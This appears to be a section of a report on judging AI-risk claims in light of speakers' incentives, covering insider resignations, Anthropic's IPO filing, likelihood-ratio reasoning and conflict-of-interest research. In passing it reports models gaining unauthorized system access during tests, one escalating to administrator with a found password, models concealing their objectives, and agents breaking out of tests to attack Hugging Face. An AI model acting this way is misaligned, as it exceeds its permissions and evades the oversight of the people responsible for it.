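Christiano left OpenAI and later returned. While he was away, he said there was a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level. Semafor reported that when he announced his return in September 2026, he warned that "most people could die". If incentives shaped his statements, we would expect him to tone down his warnings when he went back. He did use the phrase "meaningful risk" instead of a number, but he also said the danger was now very near.

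### Those who stayed

Colleagues who kept their jobs and shares backed Coxon within hours. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan that was clearly on track. The pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". By then, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed the July letter on slowing down, Fortune (2026) reported.

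In June 2024, PBS reported on a letter from current and former OpenAI staff that accused AI companies of putting profit ahead of safety. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while most of the former employees gave theirs. This is what one would expect if working for a company makes people less willing to criticize it openly, and it suggests that employees' public statements can understate the concern inside a company.

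Hubinger's openness is harder to interpret. Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." An employee who repeats what the chief executive believes takes little risk. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger also stressed that current models posed a low risk and that he was worried about AI that improves itself. That message would suit a company that wants to warn about future AI while vouching for its current product, though it may also be true.

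Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, said that he and his colleagues would sacrifice all their equity to improve humanity's chances. Zeteo asked whether they would still do so once Anthropic's share sale had made them rich. Thomas may mean it, but he gives up nothing by promising to make a sacrifice later.

The people who left and the people who stayed disagreed mainly about the remedy. Coxon wrote that slowing down might require a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concludes that the quarrel was about "who gets to hold the wheel" and never about the danger. Amodei's remedy does leave his company in business, but Paddo's conclusion goes too far, because two people who agree about a danger can honestly disagree about whether China would respect a ban.

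### How much Alexander's examples prove

Alexander bases his case that AI companies did not make up the danger on histories like these, and others who were there agree with him. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, writes in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that she has been close to the field since at least 2009, before any of the prominent AI companies existed. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that the theory that AI risk is a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca, though he acknowledged that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

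On the narrow question of who invented the worry, the dates settle it. They don't show that the founders' concern is independent evidence of danger, because worried people may have been especially likely to found these companies. Suppose that 10% of AI researchers were worried about extinction in 2013, and that worried researchers were five times as likely as the others to start a company devoted to safe AI. The share of worried founders would be

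(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 36%,

even though nobody had changed their mind and nine in ten researchers were unconcerned.

Anthropic recruits in the same way. Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the field's largest funder to help design the character of Anthropic's models, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent years studying whether AI might destroy humanity, and had published an estimate of the risk long before Anthropic hired him. A count of worried employees at the company would now include him, but his job didn't cause his worry, and his worry isn't evidence of what a typical AI researcher thinks.

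Alexander also chose his examples. He names five people who left companies or turned to campaigning, and says there are dozens more. To find out whether leaving makes people more alarmed, we would need a list of everyone who left in a given period, including those who went on to build something else and never mentioned extinction. If 2,000 researchers had left AI companies since 2020 and 40 had issued warnings, those 40 would be only 2% of the total. The surveys of AI researchers support him better than any list of names, because nobody assembled them to make a point.

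Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked for Google for ten years, which makes the example weaker than he suggests. Alexander is also harder on LeCun than on Amodei, even though LeCun's early views should clear him of suspicion if Amodei's do.

People who leave also have incentives. Kokotajlo and Christiano each founded a non-profit that depends on donors who take AI risk seriously, and Bengio now leads one. Coxon became famous overnight. Sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, and that three accounts covering AI policy shared his post within 15 minutes. Paddo replies that this was an ordinary press embargo, which is probably right. Coxon still planned for a large audience, as most people with a warning would.

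### Sincere people can be wrong

David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, accepts that the insiders mean what they say but calls them ideologues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026). He says nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community, a movement that grew up around online writing about how to reason well. Its members find jobs, money and partners through one another, and he thinks they have talked each other into an extreme belief. "Just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*," he writes. He also doubts that resigning was much of a sacrifice for Coxon, whom he expected to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week.

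Karpf is right that sincere people can be mistaken. If Hubinger, Marks and Benton learned their views from the same few writers, their agreement is weak evidence, as it is among forecasters who follow one another. This explains how they could be wrong but doesn't show that they are, and calling their close community a cult, as Karpf does, doesn't refute its arguments. His explanation also fits Hinton and Bengio poorly, since both had long careers in mainstream AI research before they became alarmed.

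He is less convincing on what the insiders want. He says they believe the industry should regulate itself, or at most that governments should enforce whatever its leaders agree on. But Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that no private company could do this safely and that governments had to step in, and the July letter also asked the US government for help.

### What executives say in private

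Coxon says executives are more frightened in private than in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their warnings were marketing. In his resignation post he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but "express fear privately". He named nobody, so outsiders can't check the claim person by person. The colleagues who called his account broadly accurate make it more believable, though they may not have been endorsing that sentence in particular. He also told Mills that staff sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing on, so some of the private fear was fear of losing to competitors.

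Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed emails from its early years, which are better evidence than recollections. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In early 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. Both men were saying much the same in public, so these emails count against the idea that they invented the danger for an audience.

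Altman's email also had an audience, though. He was writing to Musk, a billionaire who had recently given $10 million to AI safety and whose support he wanted. Musk's lawsuit accused Altman of exploiting Musk's concern about AI to win his trust. Altman's blog post came before the email, but Musk had already been warning the public about AI for months when the post appeared. So even the earliest evidence about Altman comes from a time when sounding worried could have helped him.

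The clearest gap between public and private statements in these emails concerns openness. OpenAI said publicly in December 2015 that it would share its research. Within weeks its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that it should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

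Other private evidence shows that people were thinking about money, but not that they thought the danger was fake. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent a dangerous race. According to Hedley's account in the *New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, Greg Brockman responded, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" In a diary entry from the same year, which came out in the lawsuit, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion.

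The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the lawyers on each side chose documents relevant to that question. They might not have produced an email in which an executive laughed about the extinction scare, even if one existed.

Most employees' public statements are never tested in court, but communications staff see some of them before publication. Carlsmith showed his post to the communications staff at both his old and new employers before publishing it, and said that he spoke only for himself. Sharing a draft this way is ordinary courtesy, but it also gives an employer a chance to object.

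### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can sue over important false statements or omissions in the prospectus that an American company files before selling shares to the public. An essay or an interview carries much less legal risk. If Anthropic's public warnings were exaggerated, one would expect its lawyers to tone them down in a prospectus.

Anthropic published its IPO filing on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts almost 70,000 words on risk, more than four times as many as Meta had. But the passage on extinction is brief and carefully worded.

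| Subject | What Anthropic's people told the public | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei: a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. Hubinger: over 10% within ten years | "Concerns have been raised" that AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks" |
| Loss of control | Amodei: AI agents might take over the internet within a year | Such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
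| Speed | Amodei: the industry must slow down | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures, which could hurt the business |

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's sentence on extinction in full. That sentence attributes the concerns to people "both within our organization" and outside it, without stating whether the company shares them. Seven weeks earlier, Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans. Investors could hardly sue over the filing's wording, because the statement that people have raised concerns is true whether the risk is 0.01% or 25%.

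Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger "quite a lot", along with its willingness to pay for safety, so that it would look like a normal business. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. In September, the news site The State of AI had predicted that the filing would describe extinction in the language of regulation and societal risk. It also noted that understating the risk would be awkward because Hubinger's words were on the public record.

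The milder wording has at least two possible explanations, and the filing doesn't show which is right. Perhaps Amodei's public figures are rougher than they sound, and nobody wanted to defend them in court. Or perhaps he believes them, and the company didn't want to frighten investors.

The filing's statements about what has already happened are more useful. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, and that one of them had used a password it found to become an administrator. It said its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people had already got around its safeguards. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also admitted its models had become better at concealing their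 objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". These disclosures deserve more trust than most of Anthropic's statements about risk because they are specific claims about its own products, they make those products harder to sell, and a court could find them false.

The warning didn't put investors off. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they ended their first day of trading, 19 November, 17% higher, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Investors could have bought them even if they thought extinction was possible. Someone who believed there was a 10% chance of it would gain no protection by buying shares in a supermarket instead, because extinction would kill him and wipe out his other investments too.

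Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic suggested a slowdown in June, days after it had filed confidentially to go public. Warnings meant to sell the shares should have stopped once investors had bought them, but Amodei published his plan for laws to slow AI down eleven days after trading began. However, employees of newly listed companies usually have to wait months before they can sell, so he and his staff still had a reason to care about the price.

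## How can a reader correct for a source's incentives?

Anthropic's leaders could gain from a higher share price whether or not their warnings are true, and MIRI thinks readers should stop arguing about that incentive. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, MIRI writes that questions about what company heads want "don't bear on the facts" about how smart machines would behave. The danger may be real or imaginary regardless of whether talking about it is profitable.

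It is too easy to find a motive for what people say about AI risk. A safety researcher's job depends on AI looking dangerous, an AI developer's profits may depend on it looking safe, and critics have explained both warnings and reassurances as good for business. If a motive explains a statement and its opposite equally well, it can't help a reader choose between them.

But alongside its arguments about machines, the same MIRI page lists people who are worried, including a Nobel laureate, the late Pope and Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and guessed in 2023 that the risk was "maybe, like, 15 percent". A list like this persuades only readers who trust the people on it, and trust depends partly on motives. MIRI accepts that readers can learn a little about how far to trust an executive from his incentives.

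### When a motive matters

A source's motive matters when readers have to take its word for something. If a company's mathematician publishes a proof and a computer checks every step, readers don't need to know who paid her. But they can't repeat her tests if she says she has tested an unreleased model and found it alarming, so they should ask what she would gain by saying so.

Many statements about AI mix firsthand testimony with speculation. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking because he had worked at the two companies for about three years. But Marcus considered some of Coxon's other claims speculative or outside his expertise, and complained that the media rarely make the distinction. A reader can accept that Coxon's colleagues were frightened and still want arguments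 that their fear was justified.

Knowing a speaker's motive can also prompt people to check evidence they would otherwise skim. In *Beware of vested interests*, Gierth and Bromme (2020) showed participants a table of statistics that contradicted the claim it supposedly supported. People interpreted the table better when a lobbyist used it to argue for his own company's product than when he argued against the product. Another source with a vested interest had no such effect, so readers can't count on suspicion to make them careful.

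### How far to move

When checking is impossible, a reader can still work out roughly how much weight a statement deserves. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would say it if the claim were true, divided by the probability that he would say it if the claim were false. The rule for using it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. The model's developer would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a warning raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. An independent expert would warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 6, so on its own it would raise the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. The warning rates here and in the table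 are invented, and the reader in the table always starts at 20%.

| Source | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Reader's estimate after a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| Independent expert | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Group that nearly always warns | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

The expert's warning is stronger evidence than the company's, even though she would miss more real dangers, because she raises fewer false alarms. Most of the argument about AI companies' motives is about this false-alarm rate. If the company would warn 70% of the time when there was no danger, its warning should raise the reader's estimate of the probability of danger only to 22%. If it would do so 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 67%.

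Nobody knows these rates, so the answer is only as accurate as the reader's guesses, which a speaker's record can improve. In 2019, for example, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because people might misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics and defenders would disagree about whether that was a false alarm or a sensible precaution.

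### Silence, repetition and over-correction

A source's silence is also evidence if the source would probably have spoken up about a real danger. The company in the table stays quiet 20% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, so its silence should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 20% to about 8%.

Silence about a risk is weak evidence of what someone believes if they had other reasons to keep quiet. MIRI points out that Altman, who had warned of extinction in 2015, listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects when he addressed Congress in 2023. A chief executive who wants senators' goodwill might leave out extinction whatever he believes, and Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks later, so the list doesn't show that he had stopped worrying.

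Repetition can make one piece of evidence look like many. If two experts like the one in the table reach the same conclusion independently, their ratios multiply to 36, and the reader should go from 20% to 90%. If the second expert has only read the first one's report, the reader should go only to 60%. Ten people repeating a single document still multiply the odds by 6, rather than by the roughly 60 million that ten independent warnings would.

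Readers can also correct too much. Someone who ignores the company's warning because of its motives keeps their estimate at 20%, when it should be 33% given the numbers. Taking the warning as a sign that the model is safe is a worse mistake, because a warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to warn about a harmless model than a dangerous one.

People seem prone to give too little weight to what others tell them, especially when it contradicts what they already think. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* explains this as a defence against unreliable speakers, whose interests rarely match the listener's exactly. But it also leads people to reject good information unless they trust the speaker or hear a convincing argument.

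### Questions to ask of a claim

These questions help a reader estimate the likelihood ratio, or find out that she doesn't need the speaker's word at all:

- What would this speaker say if the opposite were true?
- What did the statement cost?
- What exactly was the question, if the claim comes from a survey, or the prediction, if it comes from one person?
- Who was left out?
- What date or event would prove the claim wrong?
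- What has the speaker done with his own money or work?

The Harvard event in the survey section shows why it matters who answered and what the organizers asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation, and that 96% of those who answered afterwards wanted the risk to be a global priority. A campaign group could truthfully advertise both results, but the audience was self-selected, and the organizers asked about advanced AI "developed unimpeded", which rules out the regulation many people expect.

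### An alarming claim: the internet within a year

In September 2026 Amodei warned that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). He meant a swarm of AI agents like those that had broken out of OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes his estimate that such a swarm could do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

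The reader depends on Amodei mainly for the timing, because he has seen models that the public hasn't. Outsiders can investigate the attack on Hugging Face, which had already happened, and computer security researchers can judge whether a swarm could keep control of so many machines.

Amodei would probably have given a warning even if there were no such danger, since he has worried about AI for years and his company's reputation rests on caution. But he would have had less reason to name a date within the year, because a vaguer warning would have served the company just as well with less risk of embarrassment. The date therefore makes the claim slightly better evidence than his general warnings.

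He gave up little by making the warning when he did. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position may lose less from a slower race than its rivals would.

Amodei's later actions are mixed evidence. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that he was "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*", and the IPO did go ahead in November. But postponing it would have made the internet safer only if that had slowed the company's work. Delaying a new model is a more direct test, and Anthropic did delay its next one. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei's main reasons were to protect the model from theft and improve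 its alignment.

Amodei was speaking for himself, so his warning leaves out what security specialists think. To get their view, a reader can look for a specialist who neither works for an AI company nor sells protection against AI attacks.

Amodei gave no probability, but his damage figure makes the claim easier to test. Someone could ask him how likely it is that AI agents acting without permission will do at least $100 billion of damage by 12 September 2027. If they didn't, that would count against him if he had said 60%, but hardly at all if he had said 5%.

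A reader might decide that Amodei was about twice as likely to give this warning if the danger was real as if it was not. If she had put the chance of such a takeover at 5%, she should raise it to about 10%. That increase justifies looking for better evidence, but not treating the takeover as likely.

### A reassuring claim: no chance of doomsday

That same month Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, according to Hong's *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (2026). The title is Huang's explanation of why other AI leaders give warnings. He had called the predictions irresponsible and unscientific in an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Both stories report Huang's opinion, so together they count as one source.

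Huang would probably play down the danger of AI even if the risk were 10%, because a slowdown would threaten Nvidia's sales of chips for training AI. He was already doing so in 2023, when models were far weaker. His consistency suggests that he means it, but also that what AI can do has little effect on what he says about it.

The time frame of his claim is unclear. CBS News describes him as rejecting predictions that AI could destroy humanity in a few years, and a 0% chance by 2030 is much easier to defend than a 0% chance ever. Taken literally, either figure would also mean that no evidence could change his mind, because multiplying prior odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. He probably meant that the chance is too small to matter.

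Huang's figure is lower than the estimates of most people who have studied the question, including the doubters. The superforecasters and sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies typically put the risk well below 1% but above zero. Unlike Huang, they don't sell chips, so a reader who wants evidence that the risk is low should prefer their estimates to his.

Huang gave up nothing by saying it, and only a catastrophe could prove him wrong. His conduct is consistent with his statement, since he still sells chips to the companies whose leaders he criticizes, but he would profit from those sales whatever he believed. He could make his view testable by giving a probability for the same $100 billion of damage by September 2027, so that the outcome would be evidence for or against both his view and Amodei's.

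Suppose Huang would dismiss the danger 95% of the time if it were negligible and 90% of the time if it were serious. A reader who thought there was a 5% chance of serious danger would then lower that estimate only to about 4.7% after hearing him dismiss it. He may still be right. But his accusation about ulterior motives doesn't support his view, because anyone can make the same accusation against him.

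### Whether declaring an interest helps

Journals, courts and regulators often require people to declare their interests so that the audience can take them into account. Experiments suggest that audiences often fail to do this, and that declaring an interest can make the speaker less careful.

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005). *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* describes how they divided 146 students into advisers and estimators, and the estimators had to guess how much money was in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the estimators guessed too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the incentive, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advisers behaved the same way when another researcher repeated the experiment with house prices.

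*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) offers two explanations for why disclosing an interest can make advice more biased. An adviser who has disclosed his interest may feel that he has given fair warning and owes the listener less. He may also expect her to discount his advice, and exaggerate to compensate. Suppose a jar holds $10, and an adviser suggests $12 if his interest is secret but $15 if he has disclosed it. If the listener subtracts $2 from the $15, she guesses $13, which is further off than the $12 she would have guessed by trusting him when his interest was secret.

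Listeners may also follow advice they distrust because they worry that rejecting it would look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. This pressure is weaker when they can decide in private, so a legislator facing a company's lobbyist is more exposed to it than someone reading a newspaper.

Other experimenters have found that disclosure makes advisers more honest when listeners can learn who misled them or punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that the advisers in those experiments knew roughly the right answer, so listeners could easily recognize a lie. Outside the laboratory, most biased advisers believe what they say, and nobody can prove otherwise.

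Estimates of extinction risk are an extreme case, because an executive will never get feedback showing that 1% or 25% was wrong. An outside tester could catch a false claim that a model passed a safety test, so such claims are closer to the experiments in which disclosure worked. The speaker's profession may also matter. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where people thought the rule was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought everyone looked after themselves.

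Ordinary readers often pay little attention to a critic's interests. For *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed three groups of about 105 people short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and someone else called it debatable. In some versions the critic had a stake, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. All three groups trusted the scientist more when the critic lacked relevant expertise. Only the student group clearly reacted to the critic's stake, which raised their average trust in the scientist only slightly, from 6.05 to 6.32 out of 10.

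Doctors regularly deal with company-funded research, but they don't respond to it consistently. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011), hospital clinicians rated a fictional antidepressant study about 31% less credible if its lead researcher had several conflicts of interest. But in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), the average credibility score among 395 Dutch psychiatrists was 4.64 out of 10 for a company-funded trial and 4.76 for the same trial without the funding notice, even though the psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on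 French general practitioners.

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found what looks like the opposite mistake among 269 American internists. MDedge reports that the doctors were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug tested in a company-funded trial than one tested in a trial that didn't name its funder, and that they marked down rigorous trials for company funding about as much as weak ones. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this concerned Kesselheim and his co-authors, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than who paid for it.

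The internists may have had good reason to discount even rigorous company-funded trials. A company can run several rigorous trials and publish only the favourable ones, as the propagandist did in the model of tobacco research. Tijdink and colleagues cite evidence that unfavourable company-funded trials often stay unpublished. A reader can't detect this from one good trial. A well-designed safety test from an AI company therefore also deserves some discount, unless the company has to publish all its tests.

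Disclosing a conflict of interest can make readers trust a source more. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found this effect with bloggers, apparently because the disclosure made the bloggers look like experts. The effect weakened when people stopped to think about the disclosure. A label such as "former OpenAI researcher" could work the same way, since it suggests inside knowledge as well as a possible shareholding.

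A number may influence even readers who know about a bias. Cain and Banker cite research in which numbers that people knew were random still influenced their estimates. It may therefore help readers to write down their own estimate before looking at Yampolskiy's 99.99% or Huang's 0%.

People should still have to declare their interests, because readers can't allow for ties they don't know about. But Cain and Banker worry that organizations will settle for disclosure instead of removing the conflict of interest. Karpf has a related complaint about Amodei's plan for outside monitoring, which Amodei compares to bank supervision. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish banks that ignore them.

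### Registering forecasts

Forecasters can make their claims easier to check by publishing each one in advance with a date, a probability and a definition of what would count as the prediction coming true. Otherwise they can advertise their successes and leave out the rest. Someone who makes ten unrelated predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has a 65% chance of getting at least one right. Readers would see the failures too if every prediction were published in advance.

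A register would also supply the false-alarm rates that the odds calculation needs. After fifty warnings about specific harms from a company or campaign group, a reader would have some idea how often it warns of things that don't happen. The register would be less useful for judging extinction warnings, because a long run of safe years is likely whether the risk for the century is 1% or 10%. Forecasters can also protect their records by registering only easy questions.

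### Bodies that report what experts agree on

Few readers have time to question every source, so it would help if a trusted body reported where experts agree and differ. The International AI Safety Report, which described the evidence dilemma, comes closest to doing this. But Bommasani (2025), who co-wrote it, argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the report's main purpose is to summarize evidence and that there is no established process for bringing AI experts to agreement.

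Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement in the Singapore Consensus, published in July after a two-day meeting. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Huawei and Alibaba, and members of campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

When people with opposing interests agree on a claim, self-interest is less likely to explain their agreement, though how much less depends on the claim. The contributors agreed that governments and companies should invest more in AI safety research, which would benefit most of the people at the meeting. They also agreed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This second agreement is more convincing because it is awkward for the companies' employees,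 although a list of contributors doesn't prove that each one accepted every sentence.

The Singapore document ranks research problems and doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. It also draws on the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on both. A minister who cites both documents for the same point is therefore relying on many of the same people, not on two independent opinions.

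Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to form a consensus, using the IPCC as a model. The IPCC chooses its authors from open nominations and requires them to declare their interests. The authors reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms tied to stated probabilities, and they may record dissent. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

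Under these rules, panel B could report the lone high estimate beside the other nine, which is more useful than any average. But Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC plays down extreme possibilities because it seeks agreement. A panel under pressure to agree might report "about 1%" and leave out the dissenter. That would be a serious loss for AI, because its experts disagree most about extreme risks.

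He suggests that NeurIPS could start with a permanent working group, a track for papers that help build consensus, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He would begin with questions that depend on technical knowledge, such as which safety tests to trust and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good indicator of how dangerous the model is. Experts could settle some of the disagreement on questions like these by running more tests.

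NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, whose employees attend in large numbers and help lead it. Bommasani thinks the organizers can manage this the way they manage reviewers' conflicts of interest. That may be optimistic, because an editor can usually replace a reviewer who has a conflict, but a panel on safety tests might struggle to find enough experts without ties to technology companies. Many computer science professors have taken money from them. The panel could still print each member's interests beside their answers, so that readers could check whether members with ties answered differently from those without.
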